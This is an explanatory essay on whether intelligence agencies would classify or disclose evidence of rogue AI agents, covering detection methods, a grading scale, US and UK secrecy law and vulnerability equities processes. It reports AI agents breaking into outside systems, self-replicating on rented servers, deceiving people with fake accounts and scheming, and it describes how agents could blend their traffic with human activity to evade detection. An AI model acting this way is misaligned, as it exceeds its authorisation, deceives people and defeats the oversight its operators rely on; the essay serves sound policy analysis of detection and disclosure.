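# Would Intelligence Agencies Classify or Disclose Evidence of Rogue AI?

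## What an agency sighting of rogue AI would consist of

Intelligence agencies are government bodies that gather information about foreign states, armed groups, criminals and other threats, mostly by secret means. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad; in Britain, GCHQ and MI6 do the same two jobs. AI agents are programs that use a large AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. In the summer of 2026, agents from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of outside organisations without authorisation during tests. The public knows about those cases because the companies, a victim and a British research institute published them. An intelligence agency might be the first to learn of the next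 case, through an intercept or an informant, and might not disclose it.

Whether an intelligence agency would disclose a sighting of rogue AI depends partly on law and policy, and partly on what evidence it has. That evidence would probably show less than the phrase "evidence of rogue AI" suggests.

### The definition and its look-alikes

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world without authorisation and outside the effective control of the people responsible for it. The loss of control can be temporary, so an agent that its developer finds and switches off after three days was rogue for those three days. A sighting is evidence that an observer has that a particular rogue AI agent is or was active.

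*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions of "loss of control", the usual term in policy documents, and finds that they disagree on whether the loss must be irreversible. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed scientific review, describes a state with no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. The paper instead sorts events by degree. A deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the paper's example. An official using a stricter definition could truthfully deny that an event involved any loss of control, even if most people would describe it that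 way.

Observers can mistake three other things for a rogue agent: a human attacker who uses AI, a permitted agent that makes an error, and a state's own autonomous cyber tool.

An apparently rogue agent may be a human attacker's tool. In 2026 the security firm Symantec captured the instructions of an agent designed to hunt for exposed AI services, steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency at other people's expense. The instructions allowed it up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). TechRadar called it rogue in the headline *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. But people had built it, launched it and told it what to steal, so it was a criminal tool with wide autonomy.

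Errors by authorized agents are more ordinary. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, but it deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) treats the outage as a small-scale loss of control. The agent does not fit the definition of a rogue agent well, because it had legitimate access to the system and nothing suggests its operators were unable to stop it.

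Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* relayed reports that the NSA has used a restricted Anthropic model for offensive hacking. An autonomous agent on such a mission would break into systems and hide, and its victim would be unable to identify who controlled it, even though a government had authorised it. An agency that detected such an agent might be seeing an operation by an ally or another part of its own government rather than rogue AI.

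A rogue agent differs from its look-alikes in who gave the order and whether anyone can still call the agent back. Network data contains addresses, times, volumes and destinations but neither of those facts, which is the main reason a sighting is so hard to establish. The best evidence on this problem comes from interviews by Bollinger and colleagues, a team of five at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. Over twelve weeks, they reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners, from AI security engineers to human-rights investigators, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets a researcher use what people say without naming them.

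One interviewee, a software engineer who builds AI products, said that an agent on a consumer device leaves the same traces as a person at the same machine. The engineer said of agents and humans, "It will be futile to try and determine the differences between them." Another, a cybersecurity director, expected a careful agent inside an institution to work only through approved programs such as curl and Nmap, so that its traffic would look like a systems engineer's. Timing is of limited help, since attackers already randomise it and an agent could keep office hours. The teams who watch corporate networks for intrusions do not currently record whether an attack involves AI, because knowing makes no difference to stopping it. Automated activity is also no longer unusual in itself, as the internet company Cloudflare attributes most web traffic to AI, according to Semafor.

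Even someone who deals directly with a rogue AI can mistake it for a person. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted malicious code that a test agent had submitted to a software project in July 2026. He argued in public with the agent's fake accounts without realising that they were AI, and for a while he doubted his own conclusions, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

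Three of the interviewees, when asked about behaviour, agreed that the most reliable clue is what an agent produces. They pointed to work far more thorough than the task requires, and to state-level skill used on a trivial target. These signs are useful for telling machine work from human work, but much less so for telling a machine that nobody authorised from one that somebody did. Symantec's criminal agent, left alone for 100,000 steps, could look just as tireless as a rogue one. All three acknowledged that they had no confirmed rogue attack to test the idea against.

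### Which agencies could see one

Little is public about what intelligence agencies collect on AI agents, so one has to reason from what each of them ordinarily does.

The NSA and GCHQ could monitor network traffic. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, needs at least eight to sixteen specialised processors to run, according to the cybersecurity director, and a small number of cloud providers host most of that work. An AI agent that relies on such a model must send every step of its reasoning to one of these providers. The director called monitoring those connections "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". However, Bollinger and colleagues concede that legitimate developers send traffic to the same places, so only unusual scale or timing stands out. An agent that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machine sends nothing to these providers. Signals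 intelligence also includes gaining access to networks and devices, and an agency inside a network may get files, payment records and perhaps the agent's written instructions.

The CIA or MI6 could have a source inside a foreign laboratory. A researcher there might know that a test AI agent had escaped, whether a manager had ordered its release, and whether anyone could still stop it. Network data lacks these facts. But the researcher's account would be one person's word, possibly second-hand, and hard to check without exposing the researcher.

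The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can use legal process to obtain a provider's logs and billing records, although a warrant is of limited use against a company abroad. Bollinger and colleagues place these records among the most revealing traces and the least accessible to outsiders. An AI agent that needs computing power has to pay for it or steal it, and fraud investigators already know how to follow unusual bills and cryptocurrency.

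National cyber centres, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCHQ), get their information mostly from victims. One interviewee pointed out that some intrusions may leave traces only the victim can see, so a centre won't learn about them unless the victim reports them. Victims' reports are much easier to pass on because they don't rely on a secret source.

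No intelligence agency appears to have published a first-hand sighting of a rogue AI agent. One would expect that silence whether the agencies had seen nothing or had classified what they saw.

The closest thing to an agency sighting of rogue AI is a September 2026 article by China's Ministry of State Security, which handles both foreign intelligence and domestic security. The article describes OpenAI agents that had turned a German programmers' wiki into a message board. Its main points, as carried in Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, read like a retelling of public reports with warnings added. andmagazine's *Part 2* gives a secondhand account of a November 2026 FBI alert, but the alert concerned hackers using an autonomous intrusion tool, so it is a case of human attackers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a first-hand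 report in August 2026, but AISI is a government research body rather than an intelligence agency, and the agents were its own test subjects.

### What open sources can show

Bollinger and colleagues wanted to find out how much people without access to secret information could detect. They list twelve observable traces and rate each for how practical it is to find and how much it would prove. The two that rate high on both counts are conversations posted online in which an AI system disobeys or manipulates its user, and the disproportionate output that the interviewees favoured.

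The posted conversations have the better record so far. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals the user did not set. The monthly count rose almost fivefold in that time. The material is useful for following a trend, but it consists of chat transcripts and interaction logs, and Arcadia Impact itself says it is not evidence of AI systems operating autonomously in the wild.

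The sign of an agent at large is a program making unexpected connections or replicating across machines. Analysts can search for it in archived records of which domain names pointed to which internet addresses, and in the public registers of encryption certificates. The paper rates the value of this evidence as high, and the chance of finding it as low from open sources but high with regulatory access to providers' data.

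The paper concludes that open sources can reveal anomalies and help build a case for better access, but cannot on their own detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Its method excludes intercepting communications or tapping a computing provider's traffic, which it leaves to institutions with other legal powers. Intelligence agencies are such institutions, and they can get roughly the information that open-source analysts lack.

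The paper appeared on 23 June 2026 and treats confirmed real-world cases as non-existent, which was out of date within weeks. The July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was also a small practical test of the paper's subject. During the intrusion, a commercial monitoring team detected two public repositories where the intruding agent had stored tools and stolen files. By the team's own account, in SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), the uploads covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108. They were still informative, and the team was free to publish what it found.

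### An agency inside a hosting firm

Suppose an agency has for some years had secret access to a foreign hosting firm's internal network, which it uses to follow a hostile state's hackers. Its analysts notice an unfamiliar customer that has rented thirty servers in five days and pays in cryptocurrency. Each new server receives the same files from an older one, starts up and rents another within minutes. Nobody logs in by hand. All thirty servers steadily send encrypted requests to a commercial AI provider. When the firm suspends two of them over a billing irregularity, the rest rent replacements.

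The agency's analysts have watched all of this happen, but they are inferring nearly everything that would make it a sighting of rogue AI.

Analysts can fairly guess from the requests that a model is making the decisions, although they cannot read the requests and an ordinary script could rent servers in the same way. It is a much weaker guess that nobody directs the agent, because an operator who gave orders once, weeks ago, from somewhere else, would leave no sign at the hosting firm. The agency does not know who built the agent or what it is for, and cannot count the copies at other firms. The agent is probably copying only its surrounding program and stored notes, while the model stays with the AI provider, because ordinary rented servers lack the processors to run a frontier model. If so, the provider could cut the agent off by closing its account, but someone would first have to tell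 the provider which account to close.

The agent's instructions might settle whether it is rogue, if they sit unencrypted among the copied files. Captured instructions showed that Symantec's agent was a criminal tool. The AI provider's records would also help, but asking for them would reveal that the agency had seen something. The agency in the hosting firm can only watch, whereas AISI was in a far easier position in July because the machines belonged to it. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that AISI noticed unusual data moving through Tor, an anonymising network, and within about an hour had stopped the tests and isolated the machines.

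### Grading the evidence

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets out a scale for events of this sort, adapted from a method that intelligence services use to warn of approaching threats. It was written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and Kelly is a former FBI agent and National Security Council official. The report lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, the pursuit of a goal that training instilled by mistake, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. An indicator is something that would be worrying if it happened, and an "indication" is documented evidence that it has. The scale has five warning levels above a baseline. In the descriptions of the levels, "production" means live use outside research and testing.

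| Level | What places events there |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Normal operation, with no indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system |
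| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology placed that summer's incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. It reasoned that the behaviour had moved from the test environment into live systems, and that the incidents shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

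The Level 2 rating is open to question. The Institute for Security and Technology counted three indicators in the AISI case (resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and three in a single case is one of the criteria for Level 4. The commentary does not explain the discrepancy. Level 2 is defensible because the incidents were few and AISI found no resulting harm. But the schema joins many of its criteria with "and/or", so two careful readers could rate the same event two levels apart, which is a large difference for an agency deciding whether to alarm a minister.

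The schema's levels measure how far an incident has gone, so an agency would have to add its own judgement of how sure it is. In the hosting-firm case, if the analysts' suspicion is right, one system displays both unauthorised resource acquisition and self-preserving behaviour. The schema lists this under Level 3, though Level 2 seems more likely given the institute's practice in August. If a criminal gang runs the servers instead, the case does not belong on the scale. Confidence should be low with a single anomaly at one firm. It would rise if the same bundle of files turned up at a second firm, and rise much further if a laboratory admitted losing an agent that matched.

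## How protecting sources and methods leads to classification

The analysts who watched thirty servers multiply inside a foreign hosting firm would almost certainly mark their report as classified. Classification legally restricts information because its release could damage national security. The agency would want to protect its access to the firm, and the rules would also protect whatever it learned there, even if nobody had decided to keep the public from hearing about rogue AI.

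### The American rules

The US government's rules for classifying information are in President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, still described this order as the one that defines the rules. No amendment or replacement was apparent by December 2026.

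An official can classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have classification authority from the president or an agency head. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories. And the official must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage".

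The categories in Section 1.4 are military plans, information from foreign governments, intelligence activities (including sources and methods), foreign relations, scientific and economic matters relating to national security, nuclear safeguards, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. Rogue AI is not among them, but the hosting-firm report falls under sources and methods because of how the agency got it. If the AI provider found the same agent in its own logs, the government would not own or control that discovery, and the order would not prevent the provider from publishing it.

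If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, officials must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, they must choose the lower one. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* notes that President Clinton's 1995 order contained the same rule. President George W. Bush dropped it in 2003, and President Obama restored it. The rule would be unlikely to keep a sighting like this one unclassified, because few officials would seriously doubt that a live access inside a foreign firm needs protection. For information from a foreign government, however, officials must presume that unauthorised disclosure would cause damage.

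Section 1.7 bans classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or organisation embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. An agency could not lawfully classify a sighting of a rogue AI to spare the American laboratory it came from, even one with government contracts, or to hide the agency's own dismissal of earlier warnings. But the ban applies only to the purpose of classification, so there is a lawful reason to classify a report that would embarrass a laboratory if it would also reveal how the agency collected the intelligence. Outsiders cannot tell whether an official classified such a report to protect the collection method or to prevent embarrassment.

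If a sighting meets every condition for secrecy, Section 3.1(d) presumes that it needs continued protection. But the section allows that in exceptional cases the public interest in disclosure may outweigh the damage, and officials should then declassify the information. The agency's head or its senior official for classification makes that judgement, and the provision gives nobody a right to challenge it in court. So the person weighing the public's need to know about a rogue agent would also be responsible for the access that publication might destroy. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, can also declassify intelligence after consulting the head of the agency it came from, and the president can overrule all of them.

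Agencies might make more use of another provision, which lets an agency head give classified information to someone without a security clearance in an emergency, to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The information stays classified afterwards, so the agency could tell the AI provider's head of security which account to close without informing the public. Thirty rented servers probably would not count as an emergency, but an agent attacking hospitals surely would.

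The report would normally stay secret for ten years, or for up to 25 if an official judged it sensitive enough, unless someone decided to release it earlier. If a journalist requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency might refuse to confirm or deny that any such record exists, which the White House order permits when the record's existence is itself secret. An agency may even classify a record after receiving a request for it, if a senior official takes part. Members of the public can also request a declassification review and appeal to an interagency panel. According to ISOO, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting there in August 2026, over half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines.

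### The duty to protect sources

In the National Security Act of 1947, Congress also made the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for protecting sources and methods from unauthorised disclosure. In *Weissman v. Central Intelligence Agency*, an appeals court read this duty to cover the source's name and, as far as the agency reasonably thought necessary, the nature and type of information the source supplied. The duty now belongs to the Director of National Intelligence, a post Congress created in 2004. Unlike the executive order, the statute has no damage test. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold what another statute protects.

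The leading case is *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which concerned MKULTRA, a mind-control research project that the CIA financed between 1953 and 1966 to counter Soviet and Chinese advances in brainwashing and interrogation. In 1977, two requesters asked for the names of the institutions and individuals who had done the research. An appeals court ruled that a researcher counted as an intelligence source only if the CIA could prove that it needed to offer confidentiality to get that type of information. The Supreme Court rejected that test. According to a Department of Justice summary of the ruling, the protection covers anyone who provides information related to the agency's intelligence function, and the justices had "unsuspecting individuals" in mind as well as recruits. On that reasoning, a technician at the hosting firm whose records the agency copies could be an intelligence source without knowing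 it.

Judges have since deferred to the agencies. A Department of Justice brief (1989) describes a case in which a trial judge read the CIA's secret affidavit and the documents themselves, then let the agency withhold them. The appeals court agreed, holding that it could not second-guess the Director unless there was bad faith or some other compelling sign of error.

*Sims* limits what a judge can force an agency to disclose, but it does not stop the agency from publishing voluntarily. The agency would still be choosing to stay silent about the hosting firm.

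British law reaches much the same result in fewer steps. Under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, serving and former members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose, without authority, any information about intelligence that they obtained through their work. Prosecutors need not prove that the disclosure caused damage. Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that comes from the agencies or relates to them, with no public-interest test, and lets other departments refuse to confirm or deny that they hold it. A GCHQ report on a rogue AI agent would be exempt because GCHQ wrote it, regardless of its contents.

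### How secrecy spreads from the source to the finding

Very few classification decisions are original. In 2017, the last year with figures, ISOO reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, as Lauren Harper notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

Derivative classification means quoting, summarising or restating classified information in a new document and carrying over its marking. The person doing this needs no classification authority but must respect the original decision. Suppose that years ago an official classified everything from the hosting firm as Top Secret and recorded that in a classification guide. An analyst who writes "an AI agent appears to be renting its own servers" follows the guide and marks the sentence Top Secret. A White House aide who puts the sentence into a briefing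 copies the marking, and the briefing stays classified for as long as the source with the longest classification period. Nobody in this process has to ask whether disclosing the fact about the agent would, by itself, damage national security.

The order requires writers to mark which portions of a document are unclassified and to put classified details in an annex whenever practicable. A careful analyst could use this to separate the finding from the source, but doing so takes effort, and if the finding is a sighting of rogue AI, it may itself point to the source.

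Originator control lets the agency that wrote a report limit how others share it. American agencies may normally pass each other's classified reports to cleared officials elsewhere in the government, but the originating agency can mark a report so that recipients need its permission first. Publishing a report is harder still, because in most cases only the originating agency or the Director of National Intelligence can declassify it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could receive the hosting-firm report and think a public alert was urgent, but have no power to release the contents. According to Harper, it is not unusual for the CIA to overrule the State Department's approval to declassify a document.

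If GCHQ had the access and shared the report with the NSA, Britain would also have to agree to its release. Intelligence allies share material on the understanding that the recipient will not release it without the supplier's consent. The White House order supports this by requiring American agencies to protect foreign information at least as strictly as the supplier does.

Governments take that understanding seriously even when the information is already public. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal published seven paragraphs about the CIA's treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The foreign secretary had objected that publication would betray American trust. The paragraphs revealed little because an American court had already made findings about the treatment, but the White House still complained, and in 2013 Parliament restricted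 the courts' power to order such disclosures. A warning about rogue AI that drew on intelligence from three allies would need consent from each of them.

### What each detail gives away

If the agency got permission to draft a public warning, companies defending their networks would want specifics. But the hosting firm would also read the warning, and so would the hostile state whose hackers rent servers there.

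| Detail in the warning | Why defenders want it | What it reveals about the agency's access |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the activity | To search their logs for the same period | The agency was already watching then, and probably from inside if no victim had yet complained |
| Name of the hosting firm | To block or check traffic from it | The firm may have an intruder or an informant |
| All thirty server addresses | To block those machines | Outsiders could find some by scanning, but a complete list suggests the firm's customer records |
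| The agent's notes or messages | To recognise it elsewhere and judge whether anyone directs it | Its requests travel encrypted, so the agency has probably read files on the servers |
| Its response when the firm suspended two servers | To learn that it replaces what it loses | The agency can see account and billing records |

The agent's notes and its response to the suspensions are the best evidence that it is rogue, but they also most clearly expose the agency's access. A warning that omitted them might describe only an automated program that rents servers with cryptocurrency. This would protect the access but give readers little reason to believe that nobody controlled the program.

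Agencies also worry about details that look harmless. In its brief in *Sims*, the Department of Justice argued that the Director must withhold such details if a hostile intelligence service could use them to infer who a source is. Lawyers call this the mosaic argument, because facts that mean little separately can be revealing when combined. The details in *Sims* were the researchers' universities and institutes, and the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold those too. Under a narrower version in the executive order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that needs protection and that the separate items do not show.

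In the hosting-firm case, the warning might give only a month and a country. The hostile state knows which firms its hackers use in that country. It learns that one of those firms closed thirty accounts that month, and that no victim or security company had reported the accounts. It can then guess where the agency was looking.

That reasoning is sound, but nobody outside the agency can test it, and even the agency has to guess which pieces of information the other side already has. Without some limit, it would justify withholding almost anything. It is most convincing when very few observers could have known a fact. Once a security company or the AI provider has described the same servers, an agency reveals much less by confirming the story.

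### Why officials classify too much

Officials also classify more than the rules justify, and their incentives help explain why. The order provides the same sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal, for knowingly or negligently disclosing classified information and for classifying information in violation of the order. But a leak can also lead to prosecution and prison, whereas overclassification is not a crime. Leaks also tend to get noticed, while people who might object to a needlessly secret report can't read it. An analyst unsure how to mark the hosting-firm report therefore has a strong personal incentive to choose a higher classification.

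In CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, recalls that the general guidance when he was a contractor was "when in doubt, mark it as CUI." CUI is a label for sensitive but unclassified records, so this is weak evidence about Top Secret reports. Still, the order's rule on doubtful cases is meant to encourage the opposite habit.

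Many of the complaints about over-classification come from inside the government. In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan found a deeply entrenched culture of secrecy. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Six years later the Pentagon's inspector general checked on 13 earlier recommendations and found that the responsible office had fully carried out two and partly carried out 11 (The Black Vault, *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information*, 2016). Over-classification was also a focus of the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025.

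ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes an August 2026 Air Force notice that linked outdated programs to high error rates and frequent overclassification. It also reports that, in a memo of 5 October, the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying documents.

Overclassification is probably common, but nobody can put a reliable number on it. ISOO stopped reporting government-wide totals after 2017 because the agencies' data were so poor, and its *Annual Report to the President of the United States* for 2024 relies on agencies' self-assessments and targeted inspections. Even the 2017 totals count classification decisions without showing which were mistakes. Complaints about overclassification cover everything from procurement files to intercepts, and secrecy is among the easiest to justify when a report comes from ongoing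 access inside a foreign firm.

Secrecy can be dangerous inside government too. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* quotes Thomas Kean, who chaired the Commission, as saying that most commissioners thought the attack would have been prevented if the FBI, the CIA and the other agencies had been talking to each other.

### Losses that agencies say they cannot show

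Agencies reply that disclosures cause real losses, but that they cannot prove this because showing that a source had gone silent would confirm that the source existed. In July 2026 President Trump said that Bill Pulte, an official in his administration, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a former official said that careless declassification could lead to the loss of cyber exploits (techniques for breaking into systems), relationships with foreign governments, and people's lives. All of these are plausible, but the public cannot tell whether a claimed loss is real or just convenient for the agency, and the most famous example is doubtful.

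In the late 1990s, American intelligence was listening to Osama bin Laden's satellite phone. On 21 August 1998, the *Washington Times* mentioned in a profile that he kept in touch by computer and satellite phone. He stopped using the phone around that time. The 9/11 Commission linked al-Qaeda's change of habits to a leak to the newspaper, and President Bush told a version of the story at a press conference in December 2005.

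Glenn Kessler of the *Washington Post* checked it that month. *Time* magazine had reported in 1996 that bin Laden used satellite phones, so the profile revealed nothing new about them, and it did not mention that anyone was listening. The *Los Angeles Times* did report the interception on 7 September, but he had apparently stopped using the phone by then. On 20 August, the day before the profile appeared, American cruise missiles had struck training camps in Afghanistan in an attempt to kill him. That gave him a better reason to stop, since the attack alone could have made him suspect his phone.

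The article may have played a part. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who had worked on counterterrorism at the White House, also blamed it, and they may have known things that Kessler did not. But the public evidence is mostly that one event followed another. If a commission with access to secret files could accept such a weak story, agencies' private accounts of their losses may also deserve some doubt.

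A case from 1927 is much stronger. That May, British ministers quoted decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to one-time pads, which nobody can break if they are used correctly, and British codebreakers could not read Moscow's most important diplomatic messages for years. Because the ministers had quoted the telegrams directly, Moscow had little doubt about how they got them. A warning that quoted the rogue agent's notes would carry a similar risk. A warning that repeated what a security company had already published would be closer to the *Washington Times* profile.

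### Disguising the source

Britain had handled an intercepted telegram far better ten years earlier. On 16 January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, sent his ambassador in Washington a telegram to forward to Mexico. It proposed an alliance if the United States entered the war, and offered to help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office, intercepted the telegram and decoded part of it. Publishing it might bring the Americans into the war, but would show Germany that Britain could read its codes. The Americans had let Germany send the telegram over one of their diplomatic cables, so publication would also show them that Britain was intercepting those cables.

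Reginald Hall, the head of naval intelligence, looked for another copy of the telegram. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico City by commercial telegraph, and a British agent there obtained that version. It had a different date and heading, and it was in an older code that Room 40 could read more fully. Britain gave the text to the American ambassador in London on 23 February. The American government then found its own copy in the telegraph company's files, and newspapers printed the message on 1 March. German officials concluded from details in the published text that the leak was somewhere in the Americas and began to look for a traitor. On 3 March Zimmermann admitted that the telegram was genuine, which ended most claims that it was forged.

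An agency can copy Hall's method if someone else could have found the same facts, as the AI provider could in the hosting-firm case. The agency could confidentially point the provider to a suspicious account. The provider could then find the server addresses in its own logs, read the agent's requests if it had kept them, and publish the findings as its own discovery. The hosting firm would have no particular reason to search its network for a spy.

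The method fails if the agent runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, because no provider has records of it. The method can also be slow. Britain waited five weeks before giving the telegram to the Americans, partly because Hall hoped that German submarine attacks would bring them into the war without it. By comparison, the agent at the hosting firm rented thirty servers in five days.

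## What equities processes decide, and what they leave out

The agency inside the hosting firm has to choose between using what it knows and telling someone who could act on it. Governments already make this kind of choice about software flaws. A flaw in Windows that Microsoft doesn't know about can let an intelligence agency into a foreign ministry's computers, but it leaves every other Windows user exposed to anyone who finds it. In an equities process, government bodies with competing interests decide whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it for use. The United States and Britain have published theirs. If sightings of rogue AI went through such a process, people outside the agency would have a say in whether those sightings stayed secret.

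### The American process

The American procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The government created it in 2010, kept its existence classified until 2014, and published the current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. The charter covers "newly discovered and not publicly known vulnerabilities in information systems and technologies". A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness, called a zero-day while the vendor is unaware of it. A vulnerability no longer qualifies once the vendor knows about it or a description is publicly available. The charter also excludes misconfigured devices, the misuse of ordinary features, and the discovery that a product has no security features by design.

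Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board. Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury and Energy focus mostly on defending networks and the economy. The CIA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, also break into networks. The other members are the State and Justice Departments, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. An official of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, runs the process, and the NSA is its secretariat.

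An agency that learns of a qualifying flaw sends the secretariat a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members. Any member with an interest at stake then has five business days to agree or object. If members disagree, their experts try to settle the matter, and the board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that loses has five business days to appeal to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reviews it every year.

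The charter lists questions for the board under four headings. The defensive questions include how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and whether users would install a patch. The operational questions cover what the flaw is worth for intelligence, military operations or police work, whether the government has another way to get the same result, and whether disclosure would reveal sources or methods. The other two headings cover relations with industry and relations with foreign partners. The board has no formula for combining the answers.

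The board can also choose options between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, tell selected organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, warn allied governments at a classified level, or inform the vendor indirectly.

The main exception covers flaws that a foreign government or private seller supplied under a non-disclosure agreement or similar arrangement, which can prevent the board from disclosing them. This resembles originator control, except that the originator can be a company. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that under the 2010 charter, agencies still had to tell the board's chair about the flaws they excluded. Another exception lets agencies disclose flaws without a board decision if their researchers or incident responders already intend to disclose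 them quickly.

The stated default is to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, defended the exception. He argued that some flaws let the government watch very capable adversaries who might otherwise escape notice, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

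### How far anyone can check the default

Agencies did not always follow the process. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, internally and without bringing them to the National Security Council. A president can also change the process, because it is set by policy and the law requires only reporting on it.

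A 2019 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to give Congress a classified annual report on the VEP with an unclassified appendix. By early 2025, the only appendix made public was the one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The law also calls for the number of disclosed flaws that vendors later patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect that figure.

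Officials have claimed to disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws that go through review. If the rate in 2023 was exactly 90 percent, the 39 disclosures would imply about four flaws kept. But the appendix omits the number kept, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rate, which would also exclude flaws that partner agreements keep out of review. A percentage also counts every flaw equally. An agency could disclose forty minor flaws, keep four that give access to almost any Windows machine, and report a rate above 90 percent.

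The ten reconsidered flaws are more informative because they show that the board does reverse itself. They also show that the government had left users exposed to each flaw for about a year or more. The appendix does not give reasons for the reversals. If other hackers had found the same flaws, that would be useful evidence of how often two parties discover the same flaw, which is a large part of the risk of keeping one secret.

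### Britain's version

GCHQ published its own Equities Process in November 2018. An "equity" is a vulnerability known to GCHQ. The criteria, which Tech Monitor reproduced, cover whether there is a workable way to get the flaw fixed, how much intelligence GCHQ would gain by keeping it secret, and how much danger that would leave for Britain and its allies. Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that the default was to tell the vendor, unless there was an overriding intelligence case against it or a risk that disclosure would make the product's users less safe.

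| | American VEP | GCHQ's Equities Process |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board of ten departments and agencies | A panel of intelligence-community experts, then a GCHQ board that includes other departments as required |
| Who has the central role | The NSA as secretariat, under a National Security Council official | The NCSC's chief executive, to whom the board's chair answers |
| Where disputes go | The National Security Council | An oversight committee, then in exceptional cases GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary |
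| Outside scrutiny | Reports to the intelligence committees of Congress | Inspection by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| Public figures | A yearly count of disclosures, in principle | None required |

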